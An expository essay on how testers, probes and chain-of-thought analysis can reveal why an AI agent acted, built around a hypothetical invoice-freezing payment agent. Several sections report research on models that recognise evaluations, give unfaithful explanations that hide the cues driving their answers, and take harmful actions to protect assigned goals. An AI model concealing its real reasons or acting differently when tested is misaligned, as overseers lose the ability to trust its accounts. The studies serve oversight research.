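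Sometimes no single outcome is enough to explain an action. Alice gives money to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes, and she would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. The full definition therefore allows us to guarantee several outcomes at once, as long as each is needed to explain the action. Alice will also receive the charity's newsletter, but she doesn't intend this, because we can explain her donation without it.

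In the *subjective* version of the definition, the diagram shows the world as the agent believes it to be. Ward and colleagues illustrate this with a familiar philosophical example. Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. He doesn't kill his uncle intentionally, because he doesn't believe the pedestrian is his uncle. Similarly, the payment agent that misread the signature rule did not intend to stop a theft, because its beliefs about the situation did not include a theft.

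### Inferring intentions from behaviour

Observers can rarely inspect an AI agent's beliefs, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition. An observer guarantees an outcome in the real environment and watches whether the agent changes its policy. If Bob stops planning the fire once he is sure of the money, the money was his reason for planning it.

Ward and colleagues prove that the two definitions agree for a *robustly optimal* agent that changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. A robustly optimal agent maximises its expected utility after every possible change to its environment. Suppose such an agent changes its policy when we guarantee an outcome that it did not subjectively intend. Because it didn't intend the outcome, its old policy is still strictly better than the new one, so the change is a mistake that a robustly optimal agent would not make.

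An ordinary agent might carry on out of habit after it has what it wanted, or change course because of something irrelevant. It may also misunderstand its environment. Observers guarantee outcomes in the real world, so their conclusions about the agent's intentions are correct only if the agent understands how that world works. Richens and Everitt's theorem supports this part of the argument, because it implies that a robustly optimal agent has learned the correct causal model.

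Ward and colleagues applied the behavioural definition to GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and the model told them to call the emergency services and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the behavioural definition, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user, which is a plausible reading of its first answer.

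In another test, the model translated a French text on how to make an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the definition implies that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. The observers had included the extra sentence to guarantee that the user had this knowledge, but more probably the model refused because the sentence also made the danger more obvious.

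The definition works better on agents trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player must reach a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers later put a coin directly in front of it, the agent kept running to the right. So getting the coin was not enough to explain its policy, although it had looked like a skilled coin collector. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change its route.

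The agent that freezes payments from unfamiliar addresses resembles the CoinRun agent that ran to the right. The payment agent would keep the payment frozen even if the bank guaranteed that the money would arrive safely, so preventing a theft was not its reason. Tests with decoupled cases use this kind of comparison to see what an agent does when the proxy is present without the justifying ground, or the reverse.

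### From general competence to one freeze

Accountability usually concerns a particular event. In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) propose a way to measure evidence that an agent intended such an event. Their main example is a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. They calculate the highest and lowest probability of the event that any reasonable policy could have produced, and call the difference the agent's *scope of agency*. The *intention-quotient* shows where the agent's own policy falls in that range, from 0 if it made the event as unlikely as possible to 1 if it made the event as likely as possible. A high quotient is evidence of intention only if the scope of agency is also high.

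In the hijacked-invoice case, the measure gives the same score to the agent that detected the hijack and the one that reacted to the address. If a freeze is certain to prevent the theft and a release is certain to allow it, the scope of agency is 1, and any agent that freezes the payment has an intention-quotient of 1. When the evidence from the event itself is inconclusive, Cano Córdoba and colleagues add similar imaginary scenarios and average the results. If the intruders had used the supplier's own mailbox, the agent that reacts to addresses would have released the money and scored 0. But an agent that freezes every payment would score 1 in all of these scenarios, just as an agent that releases every payment can appear to be good at recognising genuine invoices.

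Suppose the company replaces its agent with one that meets the conditions of both Richens theorems, with a regret of no more than £1 per invoice. The company now has good evidence that the agent has learned how hijacks, addresses and bank reports are related. The agent could still have a habit of freezing payments when an invoice comes from an unfamiliar address, even after the supplier has confirmed it. If one invoice in 200 comes from a confirmed new address, and wrongly freezing each payment costs £200, the habit adds £1 to the average cost per invoice. The agent can therefore have an accurate model of hijacks and still freeze today's payment because of the address.

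An observer who recovered the model from the agent's choices would still not know which of the two produced this freeze. The observer learns the hijack rate from the agent's choices across many goals or many changed environments, and the process behind those choices may play no part in today's decision. Researchers can look for the cause by probing and altering the agent's internal states, but that requires access to more than its behaviour.

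## How can tests tell a right action from one done for the right reason?

If hijacks and unfamiliar addresses almost always occur together, we cannot tell from an agent's ordinary record which of them it responds to. A tester can find out using decoupled cases, where one occurs without the other. The tester changes the justifying ground (the hijack) while holding the proxy (the unfamiliar address) fixed, then changes the proxy while holding the ground fixed, and sees which change alters the agent's action.

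### Separating the hijack from the address

The agent cannot detect a hijack without some sign of it, so the tester also has to supply evidence. In the cases below, the supplier's bank credibly reports every hijack, and the supplier confirms every genuine invoice through a trusted contact. The evidence matches the facts, so objectivists and perspectivists agree on the right answer.

| Invoice | Agent that responds to the hijack | Agent that responds to the address |
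|---|---|---|
| Hijacked, unfamiliar address | Freezes | Freezes |
| Genuine, familiar address | Releases | Releases |
| Hijacked, familiar address | Freezes | Releases |
| Genuine, unfamiliar address | Releases | Freezes |

The tester starts with a hijacked invoice from an unfamiliar address. Only the first agent acts differently if the invoice is genuine and confirmed but the address stays the same, and only the second does if the invoice is still hijacked but comes from the supplier's usual address.

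The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza used a similar idea in their 1998 account of responsibility. *Against Coercion* (2026) explains that an agent is weakly responsive to reasons if, in at least one alternative scenario, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act otherwise and act on it. This is an easy standard for a payment agent to meet. It could release one payment because the supplier had confirmed the invoice, and still react to the address in every other case.

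A test also separates only the features that the tester has thought to separate. An agent that freezes any payment whose records contain the word "compromised" would pass all four cases above if the bank's reports used that word. To catch it, the tester needs a case in which the bank writes that an account was compromised last year and is now safe. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes this problem in research on neurons that seemed to respond to moral standards. The original pairs of sentences differed in both wording and subject matter, so the researchers wrote new pairs that held one of the two fixed. They found that the neurons responded more to the subject matter than to the moral standard. Testing every combination of features soon becomes impractical, since three features that can each be present or absent give eight combinations, and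 ten give 1,024.

### What ten cases can show

Suppose the agent has handled 100 ordinary invoices, and in each one a hijack and an unfamiliar address were either both present or both absent. We would expect the same actions whether the agent responds to the hijack or to the unfamiliar address. If it has a 0.9 probability of acting correctly under either hypothesis, the likelihood ratio for each correct action is 0.9/0.9, or 1, so even 100 correct actions would not favour one hypothesis over the other.

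Now give it ten decoupled cases. An agent that responds to the hijack is right with probability 0.9, and one that responds to the address with probability 0.1. Each right answer multiplies the odds in favour of the hijack hypothesis by 9, and each wrong answer divides them by 9. If the agent gets eight right and two wrong, the evidence favours that hypothesis by

9⁸ ÷ 9² = 9⁶ = 531,441 to 1.

Even someone who initially thought the address hypothesis was a thousand times more likely should now favour the hijack hypothesis by about 531 to 1.

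This calculation compares only two hypotheses. An agent that responded to the address in one case out of eight and to the hijack in the rest would be right 80% of the time. Eight right answers out of ten fit that agent slightly better than one that always responds to the hijack. So the test makes it very unlikely that the agent relies only on the address, but it doesn't rule out that the agent sometimes relies on it.

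The result also depends on the probabilities, which the tester should choose before seeing the answers. If they were 0.7 and 0.3, the same eight right answers would favour the hijack hypothesis by only about 161 to 1. The cases must also be independent, meaning that under either hypothesis, getting one right makes the agent no more likely to get another right. Suppose the tester wrote only five invoices and used each twice with a different supplier's name, and the agent always gave both copies the same answer. Eight right answers would then count as four right out of five, and the odds would fall to 9³, or 729 to 1.

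Five right answers out of ten would favour neither hypothesis, because the factors of nine for each would cancel out. Each hypothesis gives that result a probability of only about 0.15%, while an agent that was right half the time would produce it about 25% of the time, so the tester should look for a third hypothesis. The pattern of errors may suggest one. If five cases were hijacks from familiar addresses and five were genuine invoices from unfamiliar ones, an agent that freezes every payment would get all the hijacks right and all the invoices wrong. So would an agent that freezes a payment if it sees either a bank report or an unfamiliar address. Testing some genuine invoices from familiar addresses would distinguish the two agents, because only the first would freeze them.

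### The facsimile problem

Researchers who test the moral abilities of language models face the same difficulty. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini distinguish moral performance, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, the ability to do so based on morally relevant considerations. They think we need tests of moral competence in order to predict how models will behave, decide how far to trust them and justify calling them moral. One obstacle, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding.

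Models may be able to guess the expected answers on existing tests because they have probably read the well-known moral dilemmas and what people have written about them. According to UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed the paper's co-author Joshua May, the researchers recommend new cases that prevent such guessing, including one about artificial insemination within a family. *Moral evaluations*, a set of Stanford teaching slides by Moore and Gottlieb, gives a pair of cases of this kind. A man is infertile, and his father agrees to help him and his wife have a child. In one version, the father insists on having sex with the wife and asks her to hide it from her husband. In the other, he donates sperm through a licensed clinic, and everyone knows and consents. In both, the child will be the husband's genetic half-brother. A model that condemns both may be reacting to the resemblance to incest,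 whereas one that responds to the deceit and the pressure on the wife should condemn only the first.

The researchers also recommend changing both relevant and irrelevant details within a single case. For example, lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Testers should also vary the format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

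May doubts that current systems are morally competent, but Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that models show real skill in normative reasoning when they decide which requests to answer for millions of users. That record is good evidence of performance but weaker evidence of competence, because most harmful requests look harmful, and a model could handle them well just by reacting to how they look.

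### Finding the relevant facts without help

Many moral tests make the relevant facts obvious. If a case mentions only a promise, a lie and an injured friend, the model doesn't have to work out which facts matter. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026), in *Discerning What Matters*, examined how much this helps. They asked six language models and members of the public to identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a judgement and say what else they would want to know. About 590 other people then compared the answers in pairs.

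The first experiment used 12 published cases. Four of the models were better than the public at identifying relevant features, and no model was worse on any of the five tasks. The second experiment used 12 new cases that left out morally loaded language and mixed the relevant features with irrelevant detail. Three models were worse than the public at identifying the relevant features in these cases, and the other three were about the same. On this task, the estimates imply that assessors would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to the human one about 53% of the time in the published cases and 41% in the new ones. All six models still matched the public at explaining why features mattered and at reaching a clear judgement.

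The new cases were unfamiliar, and their moral cues were harder to spot than those in the old cases, so the experiment doesn't show which difference lowered the models' scores. Kilov and colleagues also chose the best human answer to each case, and they acknowledge that differences in writing style may have influenced the assessors. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

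The design is still useful for testing a payment agent. A prompt such as "the bank reports a hijack; should you freeze the payment?" gives the agent the relevant fact and suggests what to do. A better test would put the report among 50 routine messages and see whether the agent finds it. But finding the report wouldn't show that the agent acted because of it, since the agent in the idle warning case had read one and froze the payment for a different reason.

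### Changing details that should not matter

Another test holds the relevant facts fixed and changes something irrelevant. Delphi, the model trained on the public's moral judgments, did badly on this kind of test. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* reports that it labeled torturing a cat "in secret" as cruel but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" as okay.

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, collected 30 short stories and 30 images with no bearing on the moral question. A third were pleasant, a third neutral and a third unpleasant, such as a story about a foul smell. The researchers placed them before cases from existing tests, including clear-cut ones such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. In the clear-cut cases, unpleasant stories made the small model Llama 3.2 3B on average more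 than 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule.

Much of that drop seems to have come from adding any story at all, because pleasant and neutral stories also made Llama less likely to choose the right action. The difference between unpleasant and neutral stories was never much more than ten points in any of the four models. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, showed no significant shift in two of the three sets of cases. The 30-point drop is therefore mainly evidence of how easily one small model's choices could be changed.

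Newer models resist simple distractions better. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, about 200 moral dilemmas. They varied both relevant and irrelevant considerations. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four, also rated all the advice, including its own, from −1 (definitely don't do it) to 1 (definitely do it). Talk about the weather made no difference, but a relevant new fact moved the average rating by up to 0.66 in everyday dilemmas. One such fact was that a guest who wants to expose a resort's misconduct has no internet access and leaves in two hours.

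But the models also responded to things that should not have mattered. Reordering the arguments reversed the advice in 13–22% of cases, usually in favour of whichever argument came last. Spreading the arguments over several messages changed the advice in 10–24% of cases. In three of the four models, the advice shifted towards the user's stated opinion, by an average of up to 6.5% of the scale.

Consistency alone would not prove much, because an agent that freezes every payment is consistent. Tennant and colleagues therefore also changed facts that should have made a difference. In dilemmas that an AI agent might face, new reasons in favour of an action barely changed Claude's rating. This result is hard to interpret, because Claude may have been too rigid or may have had good grounds for caution, and the test does not specify which rating is right.

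### Sparing animals when morality counts

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would use extra fuel to avoid killing animals. Each of nine language models drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it, which used no extra fuel, or go around it, which usually used two extra units. Hitting a rock used up ten units and dented the tractor. Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so the models understood the controls and how their choices affected fuel.

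Under one briefing, the crew's score depended on the harvest, teamwork and the driver's "morality", which was left undefined. A neutral briefing left out morality, and neither briefing mentioned animals. The table shows how often each model drove over an animal that blocked its way. It omits Claude Sonnet 5 because its results under the two briefings were not comparable.

| Model | Morality in the briefing | Neutral briefing |
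|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The animals were the same under both briefings, so if harm to an animal had been enough to make the first six models avoid it, they would have spared most of the animals both times. Under the moral briefing, Haiku reasoned that a pig was a living creature and that a genuinely moral agent would avoid harming it. Under the neutral one, it called the pig "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free". DeepSeek considered whether it was supposed to avoid animals, noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty, and drove on.

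Brazilek and colleagues observe that under the moral briefing, the reasoning they quote starts with the scored criterion and then turns to the animal. Even if that reasoning is accurate, the models may have spared animals to raise their score, or the criterion may have reminded them to consider the animals' welfare. The moral briefing also told the models to behave as they judged a moral agent should, so it combined an instruction with an incentive. Testing one briefing with only the instruction and another with only the scoring would help to separate their effects.

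The hay bales in the field provide another comparison. Terra and Sol both spared over 99% of the animals under the moral briefing, but Terra drove over 70% of the bales and Sol only 1%. Terra was therefore distinguishing animals from objects. Sol may have been avoiding damage of any kind, and it discusses pigs and bales in much the same terms in its messages to the crew. Without the bales, the two models would have looked equally concerned about animals.

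All nine models drove over wild animals more often than farm animals, by between 0.6 and 24.5 percentage points. If the type of animal made no difference, all nine differences would go in the same direction only about four times in a thousand. The models may have been protecting the farmer's property, though some of the wild animals, such as mice, could also count as pests.

The moral briefing's effect was fragile. The briefing included four bullet points about how the tractor works, none of which mentioned animals. The share of animals Gemini drove over was 39% with those points and about 4% without them. Filler text of the same length caused no such increase.

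The benchmark's encounters are not all independent, because a driver that goes around an animal leaves it alive and may meet it again. Such repeat meetings made up 70% of Terra's 712 encounters. Brazilek and colleagues therefore treated each of a model's 30 shifts as one observation in their statistical tests.

### What if the agent recognises the test?

An agent that knows it is being tested might attend to bank reports during the test and go back to relying on addresses afterwards. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mixture of 413 test transcripts and 333 transcripts of real use, and asked which were tests. The models ranked a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen transcript of real use between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did best among that company's models.

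This shows that models can recognise many tests when asked to, but not that they look for tests unprompted or behave differently when they find one. The evidence on that is mixed. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an outside evaluator declined to assess one model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. But the same paper cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would.

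Brazilek and colleagues checked this by telling Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku that their shift was an evaluation. The share of animals Sonnet drove over fell from 19% to 10%, while the change for Haiku was too small to be significant. When the researchers said that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, both models drove over fewer than 1% of them. Telling a model what a test measures can therefore change its behavior much more than telling it only that it is being tested.

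An agent may find decoupled cases especially easy to recognize as tests because they combine features that rarely occur together. A company can make them less conspicuous by copying real invoices, changing one detail in each copy and mixing the copies into the agent's normal work, with a safeguard that stops any real money from moving.

### Other reasons that fit the same choices

An agent can also produce a good result without making the choice the tester cares about. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave the model Qwen2.5-32B conflicts in which it had to do something harmful or give up its goal. They presented the same conflicts in several ways, from a choice between two options to a simulated mailbox that the model had to search for the facts. They split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

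harmful-action rate = chance of reaching a decision × chance that the decision is harmful.

Suppose one agent reaches a decision in 10% of its runs and chooses harm in half of those, while another always reaches a decision and chooses harm 5% of the time. Both have a harmful-action rate of 5%, but the first is far more dangerous once it gets better at navigating its environment. In the simulated environments, Qwen's low harmful-action rates came mostly from runs in which it never reached a decision, not from refusals. Likewise, a payment agent that never releases money to thieves might not be getting far enough through its records to release any money at all.

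An agent that gets every decoupled case right may still have an ulterior motive. It might freeze hijacked payments to protect the company's money or, like Kant's shopkeeper, because its overseers rate such freezes highly. To separate these motives, the tester needs cases in which the overseers would reward the wrong action. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar problem in research on deception. An experiment can give evidence of a mechanism that produces deception even if the deceptive objective came from outside the model.

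### Why did it freeze this payment?

A pattern across many cases doesn't settle why the agent froze one particular payment. Suppose tests suggest that it responds to the hijack in seven cases out of eight and to the address in the other. Today a hijacked invoice arrives from an unfamiliar address, along with a report from the bank. The agent would be equally likely to freeze the payment whichever of the two it was responding to, so the freeze isn't evidence for either reason. The chance that it was responding to the address is still one in eight.

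The company could run the same case again with the supplier's usual address. If the agent now releases the payment, the address probably made a difference. If it freezes the payment again, the address was not necessary, but it could still have been the agent's reason the first time, with the bank's report as a backup. Removing the report and keeping the address has the same weakness, because if either is enough by itself, the agent will freeze the payment in both reruns.

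Many language models also choose partly at random, so the company would need to run each version several times to learn how often the agent freezes such a payment with and without the report. To find out what happened on the first run, the company would have to examine records from that run, such as the agent's written reasoning or its internal activity.

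## Can an agent's own account or its internal states reveal why it acted?

Most current language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. This text is the obvious place to look for why an agent froze a payment. An explanation is faithful if it names the considerations that produced the decision, but models often write sensible reasoning that leaves out whatever changed their answer.

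### Planting a cue

Researchers seldom know what produced a model's answer, so they test faithfulness by adding an influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, record the answer, then ask again with a cue that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the cue was probably responsible, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue.

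*CRoS* (2026) gives a typical example. Seven models correctly answered 1 to a question about a number sequence. When given a hint that the answer was 0, all seven switched to 0, and most justified the new answer without mentioning the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they biased models by arranging the answers in a pattern or attributing an answer to an authority, and the models' explanations omitted these influences.

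Anthropic's 2025 study "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. It used six kinds of cue, including the user's own opinion, a visual pattern and an answer in the question's metadata. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the cues that changed its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length is not a sign of honesty. When training rewarded models for exploiting cues, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A payment agent that learned through rewards to react to unfamiliar addresses might mention this just as rarely.

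Young then tested 12 openly available models on 498 questions. Disclosure rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached about 75%, nearly twice the earlier figure, but the two studies differed in their prompts, model versions and scoring.

The scoring method alone makes a large difference to the measured rate of disclosure. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 switched answers in three ways. A search for set phrases found disclosure in 74.4% of them, and adding a panel of three language models raised this to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning treated the cue as a reason for the answer, found disclosure in only 69.7%. If a payment agent writes, "The sender's address is new, but the bank's report settles the matter," a phrase search would count the address as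 disclosed, even if the address alone caused the freeze.

In a keyword count, Young found acknowledgments of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but in only 28.6% of their final answers, so a company that stores only its agent's final messages could lose most of these acknowledgments.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested commercial systems on medical questions. Misleading hints switched 72–82% of the answers to the wrong option. Claude acknowledged about half of the misleading hints, while ChatGPT and Gemini acknowledged almost none.

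### Cues that take work to follow

Newer results suggest that whether a model discloses a cue depends on how hard the cue is to use. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on science questions that each model could usually answer. Simple cues stated a wrong answer in the text around the question, while complex cues gave a rule from which the model had to calculate the wrong answer.

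All 11 models followed simple cues more often than chance, and many frequently did so without disclosing it. GPT-5.5 chose the cued answer without mentioning the cue 38 percentage points more often than it chose that answer when there was no cue. For two other models, the difference was only 3 points. With complex cues, the difference fell close to zero for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex cues but almost always disclosed them.

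One explanation is that a model can take in a simple cue before it writes anything and then use its written reasoning to rationalise the answer, but has to work through a longer calculation in writing, which leaves a trace. This explanation is incomplete, because the models also tended to disclose cues they could have decoded without writing. Dhoot and colleagues warn that such disclosure might disappear if developers trained models against a monitor that reads their reasoning. They also can't tell whether models ignored complex cues because they failed to decode them or because spelling out the reasoning made them less inclined to follow the cues.

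An agent could react to a simple cue, such as an unfamiliar address, without mentioning it in writing, whereas checking a bank's report against the invoice takes several steps. Written reasoning may therefore be least informative about such simple proxies.

Dhoot and colleagues also separate how often a model follows cues from how often it conceals the ones it follows. GPT-5.5 concealed the largest share, although it followed simple cues only moderately often. After an incident, the concealment rate matters more, because the agent has already acted and the company wants to know whether to trust its account. Training can also move the two rates in opposite directions. After learning from example answers, one model, OLMo 3, followed more cues but concealed a smaller share of them. After a later stage, which trained it to prefer some answers to others, it followed fewer cues but concealed a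 larger share.

Researchers can also test the written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same, it did not depend on those steps. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, report that answers often stay the same after such edits. A model can also work backwards from an answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a trigonometry problem to which researchers added a hint that the answer was 4. The model's written steps looked like a derivation, but its internal activity showed that it had started from 4 and produced an intermediate value, 0.8, that would lead there.

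### A true justification can be an unfaithful explanation

In the idle warning case, the agent has read the bank's report of a hijack but freezes the payment because it mistakes the invoice for a duplicate. Suppose the agent writes this reason in its log: "The supplier's bank reports that intruders have taken over the account." The statement is true and the hijack justifies the freeze, but the explanation is unfaithful because the report played no part in the decision.

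| Version | Reason in the log | Does it justify the freeze? | Is it faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected hijack | The bank's report | Yes | Yes |
| Idle warning | The bank's report | Yes | No |
| Idle warning | The invoice is a duplicate | No, because it isn't one | Yes |

A reviewer who only checks the log against the facts will prefer the second entry to the third, even though the company could use the third to find out what to repair. If developers reward agents for explanations that reviewers like, the agents may learn to write entries like the second. Such entries would also not satisfy laws that require a company to describe the procedure it actually applied.

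Language models are good at producing impressive justifications. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, gave 13 models six classic moral dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. They sorted more than 600 answers using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal ethical principles. About 86% of the answers fell in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. Neither the dilemma nor the prompt made much difference. Some models argued from high principle but chose an action that seemed to fit a lower stage.

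Kasat and colleagues suspect that training has taught models the language of mature moral reasoning without the reasoning itself. But a lawyer devoted to human rights might also sincerely invoke the same principles in every case. The mismatches between argument and action are stronger evidence. However, a language model assigned the stages, and Kohlberg's stages classify how people argue more than what they choose. Someone at any stage could argue for or against stealing the drug.

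In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) examined how training and instructions change the reasons models give. They trained one version of LLaMA-3.2-11B on everyday advice about fairness and cheating, and another on the same advice rewritten to favour self-interest. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to expose favouritism at work. Two researchers classified 20 explanations for each combination of model and instructions, without knowing which combination had produced each one.

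| Model | No extra instructions | Told to value honesty and fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% safety rules, 40% moral principles | 100% moral principles |
| Trained on self-interested advice | 85% self-interest | 100% moral principles |

Instructions could also push the other way. A prompt that encouraged norm-breaking led the original model to give self-interested reasons 85% of the time.

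These changes don't show that the explanations were unfaithful, because training on self-interested advice also changed what the model did. Its new reasons may partly have reflected the new causes of its behavior. But the results show how easily instructions can change the kind of reason a model gives. A company that tells its agent to explain every freeze as fraud prevention may get that explanation regardless of why the agent acted.

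Nguyen and colleagues argue that stated reasons are useful evidence even when a model makes them up afterwards, because accountability concerns the account an actor gives. They also used these reasons to trace a model's behaviour back to its training data. Their defence of stated reasons works when the question is whether a stated reason is acceptable, but it doesn't help with the idle warning, where the stated reason is excellent and something else is at fault.

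### What a probe shows

If the agent's account is unreliable, the company can look inside the model. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations at each of its layers. To build a probe that reads from them whether there was a hijack report, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Collect several thousand past cases, half with a hijack report among the records and half without.
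2. Run the model on each case and save its activations at one layer, just before it decides what to do.
3. Give each number in the activations a weight, multiply the numbers by their weights and add up the results. A positive total means "report present" and a negative one "report absent".
4. Adjust the weights until the totals are right for as many of these cases as possible.
5. Test the finished probe on new cases.

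The probe receives only the activations, not the records. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes a claim. If the probe does well on new cases, the activations carry information that distinguishes cases with a report from those without.

A probe's success in detecting information inside a model doesn't show that the model used it. For example, an agent's internal state might consist of just two numbers. The first is 1 if the records contain a hijack report and −1 if they don't. The second is 1 if the invoice looks like a duplicate and −1 if it doesn't. The agent freezes a payment whenever the second number is 1. A probe that uses only the first number will detect hijack reports perfectly, although that number never affects what the agent does.

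A probe may also detect something other than what its designer intended. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that seemed to detect whether a model took a statement to be true. The training data contained statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When they added negations, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would achieve. If hijack reports and unfamiliar addresses usually occur together, a probe for the first may detect the second instead, so its training data should include cases where one occurs without the other.

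### Altering an internal state

Researchers can test whether a model uses a piece of information by changing the internal state that carries it and seeing whether the output changes. In the two-number agent, switching the first number from 1 to −1 leaves the payment frozen, but switching the second releases it.

Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment of this kind. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers suppressed that feature and inserted the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The original answer therefore depended on an intermediate step involving Texas.

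Other experiments have found information inside a model that seemed to have little effect on its behaviour. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, started from a finding in behavioural economics that people tend to take more risks after a loss that exists only on paper than after one they have settled. They wrote 756 pairs of scenarios that differed in whether a gain or loss was settled, and recorded the activations of a small model, Gemma 3 4B. Subtracting the average activations for paper outcomes from the average for settled ones gave a direction, a pattern of numbers that also distinguished the two kinds of outcome in new scenarios.

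They then added this pattern to the model's activations while it chose how much to bet, from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in its bets was zero at every strength they tried. The average bet rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed the model towards "settled", but it also rose by 12 francs when they pushed towards "paper". If the model had relied on this pattern, opposite pushes should have moved its bets in opposite directions.

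Walsh and Barkett conclude that information can be readable without controlling behaviour. But when they asked the model directly whether an outcome was settled, a similar push raised the share it labelled as settled only from 14% to 20%. So the push may not have changed the model's information much, in which case the unchanged bets are weak evidence about whether the model used it.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analyzed a probe that detects whether a statement is true. They told the model Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly, and used a second network to split its activations into thousands of components, or features. Then they ranked the features twice, once by how heavily the probe relied on them and once by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both lists.

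| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| High on both lists | 13% to 27%, depending on how many |
| High on the probe's list only | 6% |
| Chosen at random | 1% |

Removing the features that were high only on the probe's list changed the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared features, but had less effect on the model's answers. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, removing the probe-only features still changed 8.5% of the answers, compared with 12.2% for the shared features.

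Intervention is better evidence than a probe that a model uses a piece of information, but it can still mislead. An edit may fail because it missed the right layer or because the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere. Even when an edit works, it can create an internal state that would never occur naturally, so researchers need to check that the model still behaves sensibly in other respects. Tiwari and colleagues, for example, confirmed that the model still answered "true" or "false" after every edit.

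### When does an internal state count as a belief?

In the false alarm, the agent's log might record that it "believed the account was compromised". Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree:

- *Accuracy.* What we read from the state should usually be true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. For the payment agent, these include clear and well-documented hijacks.
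- *Coherence.* The readings should fit together. If the state marks "intruders control this account" as true, it should mark "no intruder controls this account" as false, and rewording either sentence should make no difference.
- *Uniformity.* The same way of reading the state should work across subjects, such as refunds and payroll as well as invoices.
- *Use.* The model should use the state in deciding what to do or write.

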